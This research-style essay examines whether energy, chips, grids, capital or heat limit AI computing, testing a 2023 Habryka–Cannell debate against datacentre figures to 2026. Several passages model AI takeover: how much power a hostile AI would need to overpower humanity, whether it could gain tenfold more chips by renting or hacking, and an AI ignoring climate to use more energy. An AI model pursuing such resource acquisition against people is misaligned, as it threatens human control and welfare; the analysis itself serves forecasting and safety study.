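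Data and chips would be obstacles as well as energy. The larger model would need 1.8 × 10¹⁸ tokens, nearly 3,000 times the unique text on the indexed web, which Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates at about 500 trillion words. The same report estimates that chip production could allow a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, about a millionth of what the larger model would need. Developers may run short of text long before they reach that scale. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a forum forecast, projects that its model for 2031 would have only a fifteenth of the data it should have.

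But the 10³⁶ estimate applies to only one way of training, and the brain is evidence that others exist. Cannell estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of only about 10 billion tokens in a lifetime, far fewer than the Chinchilla rule would require for a network with 10¹⁴ or more connections. He estimates that 30 years of human learning takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. If a brain 10,000 times larger could learn from the same amount of experience, it would need 10²⁷ to 10²⁹ operations. The upper figure would take 28 terawatt-hours, about a thousandth of the electricity the world consumes in a year. Nobody knows how to train an artificial network that well on so little data. The 10³⁶ estimate is therefore a good argument that present methods can't produce a factory-sized mind, but only weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do with better methods.

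Running the larger model takes far less power than training it. Cannell equates human thought with about 10 tokens a second. At that speed, the human-level model needs 180 watts and the larger one 1.8 megawatts. Storing the larger one at one byte per parameter takes about 320,000 Rubin GPUs. These draw 0.8 gigawatts when busy and could run several hundred copies at once. So one power station could run Habryka's "brain the size of a factory", although the world couldn't train it with current methods.

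The same asymmetry means that whoever trains a human-level model can immediately run a great many copies of it. Suppose training takes T seconds and each copy handles r tokens a second. The computers used for training can then run

(6ND / T) / (2Nr) = 3D / (Tr)

copies. The size of the model cancels out, and so does the efficiency of the chips. With 180 trillion tokens, three months and 10 tokens a second, the answer is about 7 million. In practice it might be ten times lower, because chips usually run a model less efficiently than they train it. Spread over 7 million copies, the energy for training comes to 400 kilowatt-hours each. A human brain uses about 5,000 kilowatt-hours in its first 30 years.

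Cannell expected a human-level AI to keep learning while it worked, which would increase the power each copy needs. Learning from a token takes three times as many operations as reading it, so the 180 watts would rise to about 550. If each copy learned different things without sharing them, it would also need its own memory. With 9 trillion parameters, each copy would need 32 Rubin GPUs drawing up to 80 kilowatts, so a 1-gigawatt station could run about 12,000 copies instead of millions. Copies that pooled what they learned would avoid most of this extra power use.

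### How many brain-equivalents it takes

If each brain-equivalent uses 1 kilowatt, Habryka's one to ten power stations could run between 1 million and 10 million of them. His claim is true only if that many would be enough to overpower humanity, and he didn't say how he thought ability grows with computation.

Altman wrote in February 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each tenfold increase in computation raises intelligence by the same amount. Habryka's machine, running on a power station's output at 1 kilowatt per brain-equivalent, would be six such steps above a single brain-equivalent. Cannell's ten billion brain-equivalents would be ten steps above it but would require ten thousand times as much computation as Habryka's machine.

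Whether six steps are enough depends on how much each one is worth. Cannell thinks the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and that about ten times more computation over a lifetime, from a larger brain and a longer childhood, was enough to produce language. If every step were worth as much as that one, six would be plenty. But the steps developers have measured look smaller. In OpenAI's results for its o1 model, 100 times more reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, raised the score on a mathematics exam from about 33% to 66%. An exam score can't go above 100%, though, so it is a poor measure of very high ability. The comparison with apes is also flawed, because much of people's advantage comes from knowledge passed down by earlier generations.

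Counting brains probably overstates what a machine needs to outdo humanity. One participant thought ten billion brain-equivalents was at least five orders of magnitude too many, and that simulating 10 million people would probably be enough. At 1 kilowatt each, simulating that many would take ten power stations, the top of Habryka's range. Others pointed out that most people spend their time stacking shelves, driving or relaxing, and that part of the world economy is devoted to fighting the rest of it. They also noted that in many important jobs, no number of average people can replace an expert. By contrast, millions of copies of one capable model could work on the same project.

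Cannell defended his figure by estimating that inventing a much better kind of computing hardware would take roughly as much intellectual work as people have put into today's chip factories. But a smaller machine can do the same total work by taking longer. If, for illustration, the work took a million people 50 years, a machine using 1 kilowatt per brain-equivalent could do those 50 million years of thinking in one year with 50 gigawatts, or in ten years with 5 gigawatts, both far below 100 terawatts. This assumes that enough of the work could happen in parallel and that experiments could keep pace.

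He also argued that humanity's strength includes its other computers and AIs. This is a better objection to Habryka, because it makes the necessary power depend on what everyone else has. AI-focused datacentres used about 20 gigawatts on average in 2025, so a hostile AI with one power station would have had about a twentieth of their power. That would probably not have been enough if the other AIs were equally capable and stayed under human control, but it might have been if the hostile AI had much better software.

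## Which inputs have limited AI computing since 2023

When Habryka and Cannell argued about energy in April 2023, no AI datacentre used close to the output of a large power station. By late 2026, at least one could use that much. The obstacles that delayed builders in between are a test of both men's claims, because Habryka had named the scarce input and Cannell had estimated how hard it would be to get more of it.

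### The first gigawatt site

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site in November 2026 at 1,037 megawatts. Amazon built it for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. The figure covers only the computing hardware; cooling and other overheads would add perhaps a fifth. Colossus 2, Elon Musk's site in Tennessee, is second at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company statements, and says about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

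The record has risen quickly:

| Date | AI datacentre with the most power | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Microsoft, Project Osmium | 95 MW |
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 MW |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| October 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |

Epoch AI calculates that the record for power at a single AI computing site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Capacity is measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 GPUs that would have the same peak rate with 8-bit numbers. The largest site had 80,000 in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, which is 9.5 times as many. The record for power rose fourfold over almost the same period. Most of the growth therefore came from using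 more power, and the remaining factor of about 2.4 came from more operations per joule.

Cannell's hypothetical site had a million GPUs and drew 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would pass a million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and its *AI data centers* still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI datacentre in November. Companies therefore took a little over three years to build what he had described.

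He expected it to cost more than $100 billion, about twice the real price. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, Huang put the cost of a gigawatt site at $50 billion to $60 billion. Loans for Anthropic's computers suggest a slightly lower figure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that lenders committed $34.5 billion for just over 1 gigawatt of Google's AI chips and $15.2 billion for buildings that can hold 1.43 gigawatts. That comes to about $45 billion per gigawatt, though the loans may not cover the whole cost.

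The next doubling will probably take longer. The largest site under construction is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 megawatts in May 2028. If no other site overtakes it, the record will have taken about 19 months to double. A larger site could still appear, because Epoch AI includes only projects where construction has started, and the fastest builders can turn empty land into a working site in under two years. Computing capacity should keep growing at nearly its recent pace, because the chips going into these sites do more computation per watt.

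### Chips, packaging and memory

Cannell's figure of fewer than 100,000 high-end GPUs a year looks too low, even for 2023. Nvidia's revenue from computing products, as Epoch AI lists it, was:

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Revenue from datacentre computing |
|---|---|
| February 2022 to January 2023 | $11.3 billion |
| February 2023 to January 2024 | $38.9 billion |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $102.3 billion |

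At $30,000 each, $11.3 billion would have bought about 380,000 H100s. Not all of that money was spent on top-end chips, and Cannell may have been thinking only of the H100, which had been on sale for a few months. Even so, the next year's revenue would have bought 1.3 million H100s, more than his site needed.

Cannell had also written that even a tenfold increase in production would take time. Measured by revenue, production rose ninefold in two years. This is fast for heavy industry but extremely slow compared with the days in which an AI is supposed to outgrow humanity.

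By 2025, Nvidia was shipping about 5 million GPUs a year, according to its CEO, Jensen Huang. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of the roughly 4.5 million shipped by the five suppliers it counts. The number of physical chips was smaller, because each new GPU counts as more than one H100.

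In 2023 the shortage was mainly in packaging, one of the last steps in making an accelerator. Packaging involves mounting the processor and its stacks of memory side by side on a thin, finely wired piece of silicon, and TSMC did nearly all of this work. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in September 2023 that the company could meet only about 80% of demand and expected the shortage to last around 18 months.

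Habryka was right that GPU production was the bottleneck at that point, not energy. OpenAI's computing used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, about a fifth of the output of one large power station, and 0.6 gigawatts a year later, according to company disclosures cited in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

Chip production still lags behind what buyers would pay for, partly because TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, takes on more risk by expanding than its customers do. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that TSMC invested about $150 billion over five years, and that Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could have covered the last three years of that investment. A chip factory takes years to build and many more to pay for itself. If demand for AI collapsed, TSMC would be left with empty factories, while Nvidia would order fewer chips. TSMC therefore has good reason to expand more cautiously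 than its customers want.

Memory became scarce later. A Rubin GPU needs 3.6 times as much fast memory as an H100. Three companies make nearly all of it, and they also make ordinary computer memory, so more of one usually means less of the other. The price of one common type of ordinary memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, according to Alderson, who blogs about technology. He thinks most delayed datacentres are waiting for power, chips, memory or construction workers, and that newspapers are wrong to blame nervous investors. That is one blogger's opinion, but the price rise is itself good evidence of a memory shortage, because the price wouldn't nearly quadruple in seven months unless buyers wanted far more memory than the factories could make.

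### Electricity produced and electricity delivered

A particular datacentre may be unable to get power next year even in a country that produces plenty of electricity. A gigawatt site needs generators with spare output, transmission lines that can carry it, and a substation with transformers large enough to lower the voltage. Before the site gets any power, the grid operator also has to check that the new load won't overload equipment elsewhere, and local authorities have to grant permits.

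A company can finish a datacentre in under two years and then have to wait for a transmission line, because lines and other grid equipment take longer to build. The IEA reported in April 2025 that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years.

A grid has to meet demand on the hottest afternoon or the coldest morning of the year, so much of its equipment is idle the rest of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in 2025 that American grids could supply another 76 gigawatts if new customers agreed to use less power at the hours of highest demand, reducing their use over the year by an average of 0.25%. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of all the world's AI datacentres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. This suggests that a lack of power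 stations is not the main limit, although the calculation covers only generation, and the lines to individual sites could still be too weak.

By 2025, grid connections had become a serious obstacle, and at Microsoft they had replaced GPUs as the main limit. Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive, said in autumn 2025 that it had chips it couldn't plug in because it didn't have enough finished buildings close to power.

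Developers' plans for new sites call for far more power than grids can deliver. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build only half of the proposed datacentres above 100 megawatts, and half of those to reach their planned capacity, so only about a quarter of the planned power would ever be used. Developers often propose more sites than they need because they don't know which will get a grid connection, and this lengthens the connection queues for everyone.

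Permits are one constraint on AI computing. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) reports growing difficulties with power, supply chains, local opposition and new legislation. Developers still proposed 84 datacentres above 100 megawatts in the first half of 2026.

Some companies don't wait for the grid. Musk's xAI started up the first Colossus in Memphis in 2024 with gas turbines on trailers, since the local utility couldn't supply enough power in time. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that developers of the largest proposed sites now plan to generate all their own electricity. They avoid the wait for a grid connection but face another for turbines. GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, ended 2025 with orders and reservations that stretched into 2029.

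### What electricity costs

Cannell warned that GPU power consumption was roughly doubling with each generation and could soon dominate operating costs. The growth estimate was close, since a B300 uses about 1.7 times as much power as an H100 from the previous generation.

The loans to Anthropic make it possible to check the second part. The company is leasing the chips for five years, and the first of its new buildings has an initial lease of ten. If each lease pays off its loan in equal yearly amounts, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 1 gigawatt of hardware running at full power costs:

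| Item | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and the systems around them | $6.9 billion | 77% |
| Building | $1.1 billion | 12% |
| Electricity, with 20% extra for cooling and other overheads | $1.05 billion | 12% |

Counting interest, staff and repairs would make electricity's share a little smaller. Excluding the building and the overheads, the share is 11%, compared with 9% for an H100 in 2023 on Ho and colleagues' estimates. The share has risen slightly, but it is still far less than half of the total.

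If Cannell's "operating costs" exclude the price of the hardware, electricity is already one of the largest items. But his argument depends on the total cost, including hardware, because energy restrains the growth of AI only if it makes people buy fewer computers. A cost that is 12% of the total reduces purchases much less than one that is 77%.

His expectation could still come true if chips became cheap. Nvidia sells its GPUs for several times what they cost to make, partly because it can't make enough of them. If competition or larger factories cut the hardware cost by two-thirds, electricity would account for about a quarter of the total cost. At today's hardware prices, electricity would make up half the total only if it cost about 76 cents per kilowatt-hour.

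These figures also explain why companies buy their own turbines. Hardware that sits idle for a year loses $6.9 billion in value, while paying twice the normal price for electricity adds about $1 billion a year. A company that already owns the chips should therefore accept very expensive power if it arrives a few months sooner. This is a good reason to believe Epoch AI's December 2025 argument that power is less of a bottleneck than many people think. But when one company pays to get turbines sooner, other buyers have to wait longer until manufacturers expand.

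### A local shortage and the world's supply

Companies are trying to get around power shortages by building elsewhere, which couldn't work if the world's total power supply were holding AI back. Uptime Institute finds that North America's share of newly planned power fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. Half a year of proposals is weak evidence, and developers may have other reasons to go abroad.

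China is a better comparison. Fortune (2025) reported that when Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI centres, people there treated the availability of energy as a solved problem. Goldman Sachs was meanwhile warning that the American grid could restrict the industry's growth. If power were the main limit on AI computing, China should have the largest sites.

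China has been short of chips while having power to spare, and parts of the United States have had chips but not enough power to run them. The world's total energy supply explains neither shortage. American export controls keep China from buying Nvidia's best chips and the machines to make equally good ones. Huawei's datacentre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI, but its power capacity was already about 150 megawatts in February 2026, a sixth of Colossus 2's. Its Huawei chips therefore seem to do less than half as much computation per watt as the chips in Colossus 2.

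New AI chips also need little power compared with the world's electricity supply. Epoch AI's estimates for two large American sites put the power used per H100-equivalent at about 850 to 1,300 watts. The 4.5 million H100-equivalents shipped in the last quarter of 2025 would therefore need 4 to 6 gigawatts before cooling. Four such quarters would need about 20 gigawatts, or 0.6% of the electricity the world consumes. Generating that much more power every year is not difficult, but it is hard to deliver it to a few dozen sites that each need their own line and substation.

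Total energy supply could still become the limit if energy use keeps growing exponentially, but a shortage of electrical transformers in Virginia does not show that it will.

### Whether money is the limit

Some people in the industry think capital is scarcer than chips or power. The Information reached that conclusion in an article about a panel discussion with executives from CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius. The article cites McKinsey's projection that demand for datacentres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would take almost $7 trillion of investment. All three companies have to buy the GPUs they rent out, and they don't have profits like Google's or Microsoft's to pay for them. Capital may well be the binding constraint for companies in that position.

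By contrast, Anthropic's low revenue did not prevent investors from funding its expansion. In November 2025 the company announced a $50 billion building programme, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors lent nearly the whole amount, much of it before revenue rose sharply. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the loans if Anthropic stopped paying. Google gave similar support for the buildings.

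Another $4.5 billion had no such guarantee, and its lenders charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed money. Part of that difference is because the other lenders get repaid first, so the guarantee itself was worth less than 2.75 percentage points. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the largest AI companies. That seems right for 2026, though Anthropic is an unusually attractive borrower and its suppliers benefit from every chip it leases.

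Money is likely to matter more later. Quartz (2026) puts the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, with $600 billion to $700 billion projected for 2026. Epoch AI expected that in the third quarter of 2026, spending by these four and Oracle would overtake the cash their businesses generate, and they would then have to borrow or draw on savings to cover the difference. If spending kept growing at 2025's rate of 84% a year, the four companies would spend $8.7 trillion in 2030, more than a quarter of current annual US economic output. Lenders would want to see enormous profits long before spending reached that level.

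### How fast money turns into computers

Cannell's main claim about hardware was that nobody can expand it quickly at any price. Anthropic's experience in 2026 fits this claim. Its annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the company's servers weren't keeping up and that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Anthropic had money, willing lenders and strong demand, but it still couldn't get enough computers within a few months.

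Companies have to order every input before they know how much demand there will be. As Axios points out, a company that buys too much capacity loses money on it, and one that buys too little loses customers. Companies also try to have chips, buildings and power arrive together, since none is useful without the others. This makes it hard to name a single binding constraint for the whole industry in 2026. For example, a company that expects its grid connection in 2028 won't order chips for 2027, so a shortage of power at one site can look like weak demand for chips.

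Renting existing computers is faster than building new ones. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to a competitor. But the supply of existing computers is limited. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million.

If each of the three had a third of those 4 million, a tenfold expansion by any one of them would have required more than 80% of all the AI chips then running, including those Google and Meta use for their own products. These figures support Cannell's view that an AI was unlikely to get ten times as many chips by renting or hacking. They don't rule out a tenfold increase for an AI that can wait several years, since the largest site's power grew about elevenfold between June 2023 and October 2026.

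## How far the energy supply itself could grow

The 19 terawatts of primary energy and 3.3 terawatts of electricity used so far in these comparisons are figures for 2025. An AI that grew over decades would face whatever supply existed by then. World energy demand has risen sixfold in 75 years, according to the Energy Institute, an average of 2.4% a year. For the United States, Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), a blog post, gives 2.9% a year since 1650. If each of these growth rates continued, a tenfold rise would take:

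| Supply | Growth per year | Years for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| World energy, 2025 | 1.7% | 137 |
| World energy, average over 75 years | 2.4% | 96 |
| American energy since 1650 | 2.9% | 81 |
| World electricity, 2025 | 3.0% | 78 |
| China's electricity, 2000 to 2024 | 8.7% | 28 |
| World solar power, 2025 | 30% | 9 |

China's row is the fastest expansion by a very large country. Its power stations generated roughly 1,350 terawatt-hours in 2000 and 10,000 in 2024.

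Even slow growth is large compared with what AI uses. The 3% rise in 2025 came to nearly 100 gigawatts of electricity, about five times what all AI-focused datacentres used. Solar generation alone rose by 600 terawatt-hours, an average of 68 gigawatts, which GreenTech Lead's *Global Energy Demand Growth Slows in 2025* describes as the largest yearly increase from any power source.

Solar power supplied 8.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, about 320 gigawatts. If it kept growing by 30% a year, it would match all of today's electricity generation in a little over nine years and reach 100 terawatts, Cannell's pessimistic figure for a superintelligence, in 22 years. It probably won't keep up that pace. Wind power, which is almost as large, grew by only 8%, and according to the Energy Institute's review, grids and storage aren't expanding as fast as generation.

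A country can add solar power quickly when panels are cheap. Solar's share of Pakistan's electricity rose from 3% to 22% in four years, according to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Solar's share can rise without the total supply growing, so Pakistan is better evidence of how fast people can install panels than of how fast a country's whole energy supply can grow.

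Past growth rates also reflect how much energy people wanted to buy. China's energy demand grew by only 2.4% in 2025 (BOFIT, 2026), but the country probably hadn't lost its ability to build power stations. We therefore can't tell from past growth rates how fast supply could grow if someone were willing to pay for as much as possible.

### How fast robots could build power stations

We can estimate the maximum growth rate from the energy payback time, which is the time a power source needs to produce as much energy as went into making it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. If all its output went into making more panels, the number of panels could grow at a rate of at most 1 divided by the payback time. At that rate, the number would double every 0.69 payback times, or about once a week in this example.

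Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. His *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, which covers energy, assumes that robots and computers do all the work and that factories run at emergency levels. With today's fuel mix, such an economy could double no faster than every seven months. If today's solar panels supplied all the power, it could double only every 17 months, because a solar-powered electricity sector has a payback time of 1.6 years. At these rates, a tenfold rise in output would take about two years with fuels and five with panels.

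Binder thinks much faster growth is possible with panels designed to last one year instead of 25. They could be extremely thin and use far less material. He calculates that a system of these panels, including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. Allowing for factories and production delays, he finds that the system could double every 16 days.

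That figure is an upper limit on growth, not a forecast. The design needs solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, an enormous number of robots, and almost no delay between one factory and the next. Binder also expects the first doubling to be much slower. Earlier in the series, he estimates that a newly automated economy would take about four years to double its energy production, because it would first have to build up the industries that make machinery.

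Other things besides energy would also hold such an economy back. In Binder's model, making energy free would only shorten the doubling time from seven months to five and a half. He thinks robots and computer chips could be harder to multiply than power stations, since their supply chains are much longer.

Materials would become scarce well before sunlight did. Binder's panels would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, though people could extract iodine from seawater and design panels without caesium. Tin would run short near 1,000 terawatts. Covering all the world's land with panels would provide about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 300 times the present primary energy supply.

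### Forethought's orders of magnitude

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, compare energy with the other ways to improve AI. The three wrote this note for Forethought, a research organisation, and call it rough. They measure progress in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were extra computation. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, they estimate this much room for improvement:

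| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | about 13 |
| Chip technology | about 2 for chips of the present kind, about 6 near the Landauer limit |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| Chip production, using all the Sun's energy | about 9 more |

The total is 24 orders of magnitude on Earth and 33 with the Sun's entire output. Habryka's "10-30 OOMs" seems less extreme if he meant all kinds of improvement combined. But more than half of the Earth-based total comes from software, which is the least certain part.

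Davidson and colleagues base their software estimate on the brain. They put a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ operations and guess that training GPT-6, which didn't exist when they wrote, would take 10²⁹. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, software would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person at learning. They add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives studying and because evolution probably didn't find the best possible algorithms. This gives a range of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

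The first step looks too large. Sharma estimates that the largest training runs of 2026 take about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, only two and a half orders of magnitude more than a human brain performs in a lifetime. If a model trained with that many operations learned as much as a person does, the software total would fall to between 6.5 and 14.5. The second step is mostly a judgement about how poorly the brain learns, and Cannell would reject it.

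The chip technology estimate agrees with the calculations for the Rubin GPU, so energy is the remaining part. Davidson and colleagues assume that manufacturers keep making chips until there is no more power to run them, which turns a question about factories into one about energy. They reach five orders of magnitude in two steps:

1. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and this share could rise a hundredfold, to between 10% and 30%.
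2. Solar power on Earth could raise the energy supply about 3,000-fold.

Both steps should be smaller. AI-focused datacentres used about 0.6% of the world's electricity in 2025, so reaching 10% to 30% now takes only a 17- to 50-fold rise. The second step also looks too generous. If the starting point is primary energy, a 3,000-fold rise would require 5.7 × 10¹⁶ watts, roughly twice all the sunlight that reaches the world's land. Binder's 300-fold rise would already involve covering every field and forest with solar panels. Multiplying his figure by a 50-fold rise in AI's share gives a factor of 15,000, or a little over four orders of magnitude.

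That is still a very large increase, but it would leave nowhere to grow food. A tenth of the land would provide 30 times the present energy supply. If AI's share of that supply also grew 50-fold, its computers would have about 1,500 times as much power as they do now.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiation. The Sun delivers 1,361 watts per square metre to the Earth's disc, which has an area of 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Clouds, ice and ground reflect about 30% of this, so the planet absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. The world's primary energy supply is about 1/6,400 of that.

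The Environmental Change Institute at Oxford estimates that heat released directly by human energy use already contributes around 3% of the current rate of warming. At that ratio, using 33 times as much energy, about 6 × 10¹⁴ watts, would heat the planet as quickly as it is warming now, even without greenhouse gases. The Stefan–Boltzmann law implies that at 100 times present use, the planet would eventually be at least 1 °C warmer.

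The physicist Tom Murphy calculated that if energy use kept growing at about its historical rate, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He doesn't regard this as a prediction and used it to show that such growth can't continue, according to UC San Diego Today. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, find that growth of around 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. Carbon-free power doesn't avoid the problem. Steiglechner, Martin and Feulner (2019), in *Estimating global warming from anthropogenic heat emissions*, point out that fusion power might even speed up the growth in energy use.

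The heating seems remote because energy use has grown slowly. At 2.4% a year, energy use would take over 190 years to reach 100 times its present level. If it doubled every year, as in Binder's automated economy, it would take less than seven years.

Solar panels can avoid much of this heating, but only over surfaces that are already dark. A panel in a sunny desert receives about 200 watts per square metre on average and turns perhaps 40 into electricity. If the sand reflects 35% of the light and the panel only 10%, the panel absorbs 50 watts more than the sand would, which exceeds the electricity it supplies. Over dark soil or the sea, there would be almost no extra heat. Balbi and Lingam likewise find that their limit holds whether a civilisation gets its energy from its star or from its own planet.

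People could therefore use at most about a hundred times today's energy supply on Earth while keeping a recognisable climate. Staying within this limit would protect people and ecosystems, but chips can work at temperatures that would kill crops, so an AI that didn't care about the climate could use more energy.

### Datacentres in orbit

Computers in orbit could run on sunlight that would otherwise miss the Earth, radiate their heat into space, and send back their results by radio or laser. To keep that heat off the Earth, the computers themselves have to be in orbit, because power sent down to computers on the ground would become heat there.

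Several companies began to pursue this idea in 2025 and 2026. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, which would put its own AI chips on satellites. In early 2026, SpaceX applied to launch up to a million datacentre satellites. Together they would generate 120 gigawatts, according to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026). That is six times the average power of all AI-focused datacentres in 2025. SpaceX presented its first satellite design, AI1, in June. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a University of Virginia report, argues that staying competitive in AI will require terawatts of power, which would be difficult for grids on the ground to supply.

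The computing hardware already in orbit is tiny by comparison. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) lists a 60-kilogram satellite that the startup Starcloud launched with one H100 GPU, and 12 Chinese satellites that have run a language model.

Sunlight in a suitable orbit is almost continuous, so a panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Whether this pays for the rocket depends on the price of a launch:

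| Launch cost per kilogram | What Forethought expects |
|---|---|
| $1,500 | Present price |
| $250 | Solar power in orbit costs the same as off-grid solar power on Earth |
| $100 | A whole orbital datacentre costs about the same as one on Earth |
| $50 | Solar power in orbit is cheaper than any present source on Earth |

The lower prices require SpaceX to fly each Starship at least ten times, but as of early 2026 it had not yet recovered and reused an upper stage. American regulators allow only 145 Starship launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt of datacentres. At that rate, launching 120 gigawatts would take 240 years. Nobody can replace broken chips in orbit, so if 9% fail each year, a datacentre loses 38% of its computing capacity in five years. Forethought doesn't expect orbital datacentres to matter before 2030, but thinks they could account for much of the new capacity built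 during the 2030s. By then, it expects chip production to be a tighter limit than launches.

### Radiators

With no air or water to carry heat away, an orbital datacentre has to radiate all of it. A perfectly black surface at 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, radiates 459 watts per square metre. Getting rid of 1 gigawatt from one side of a panel therefore takes

10⁹ / 459 ≈ 2.2 million square metres

or 2.2 square kilometres. A panel that radiates from both sides needs half as much area, but real panels also absorb heat from the Sun and the Earth. Published figures differ widely:

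| Radiator | Watts per square metre of panel | Panel area for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | 166 | 6.0 km² |
| BCG, for a 100-kilowatt satellite | 250 | 4.0 km² |
| Forethought, at 20 °C | 633 | 1.6 km² |
| Forethought, at 40 °C | 866 | 1.2 km² |

SpaceWar uses the space station's figure to argue that orbital datacentres would need far more radiator area than their promoters claim, and attributes the low figure to plumbing, structure and the angle of the panels. A better explanation, from Forethought, is that the station's coolant leaves its radiators at about −40 °C. By Forethought's formula, a panel at that temperature sheds 170 watts per square metre, almost exactly the station's figure. Most of the station's panels are presumably warmer than the coolant at the outlet, so the factors SpaceWar lists may still explain part of the low figure.

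BCG, a consultancy, expects lighter panels and better coolant loops to cut its estimate of the radiator area by more than half. It also reports that SpaceX has shown radiators of 110 square metres. If each of the million satellites uses 120 kilowatts and has one such radiator, the radiator must shed about 1,100 watts per square metre. By Forethought's formula, it would have to run at about 56 °C, near the top of the range that present chips would allow.

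The solar panels would weigh more than the radiators. Generating 1 gigawatt with panels like those on SpaceX's communication satellites would take about 8 square kilometres of them, weighing 17,600 tonnes. Forethought's cooler radiators would weigh about 5,700 tonnes, enough to fill 38 Starships. No one has flown radiators as light as these.

Power density therefore matters much more in orbit than on the ground. In a datacentre on Earth, water carries heat out of a compact hall and into a river or the air. In orbit, every extra watt needs more radiator and solar panel area, and the only way to shrink the radiator is to run it hotter. Heat loss rises with the fourth power of temperature, but chips slow down at around 85 °C, so the coolant can't be much hotter than 60 °C.

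A designer can respond by building many small satellites or one very large station. Current laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second over thousands of kilometres, and Google hopes for 1 to 2 terabits a second between satellites that fly close together. The fibre link between WhiteFiber's two sites carries 111 terabits a second. Training a large model across satellites would therefore be difficult, but running millions of separate copies would be much easier. Starcloud wants to attach modules of about 40 megawatts to a shared structure so that fast cables can connect them, but nobody has assembled anything like it in space. Neither design limits total power, because each new satellite or module brings its own panels and radiators.

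### The Sun's whole output

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 20 trillion times the world's primary energy supply. This is the upper limit for a civilisation powered by one star's light. Energy use would reach it in almost 1,300 years at the historical growth rate of 2.4% a year, or in 44 years if it doubled every year.

People disagree about whether such numbers have any practical meaning. Sharma treats everything beyond capturing the sunlight that reaches the Earth as a thought experiment. At the other extreme, one forum commenter thinks a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors around the whole Sun, is plausible within five years of AGI if nobody restricts growth. That would require energy use to double about every 41 days. Binder's panels could in theory double faster, but he designed them for the ground, with ore, factories and transport nearby. *Why we should think a little harder*,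 an essay about what a Dyson sphere would require, cites his work as the only public analysis of this kind that its authors know of. The Sun's output is a firm upper bound, but estimates of how fast anyone could approach it are mostly guesses.

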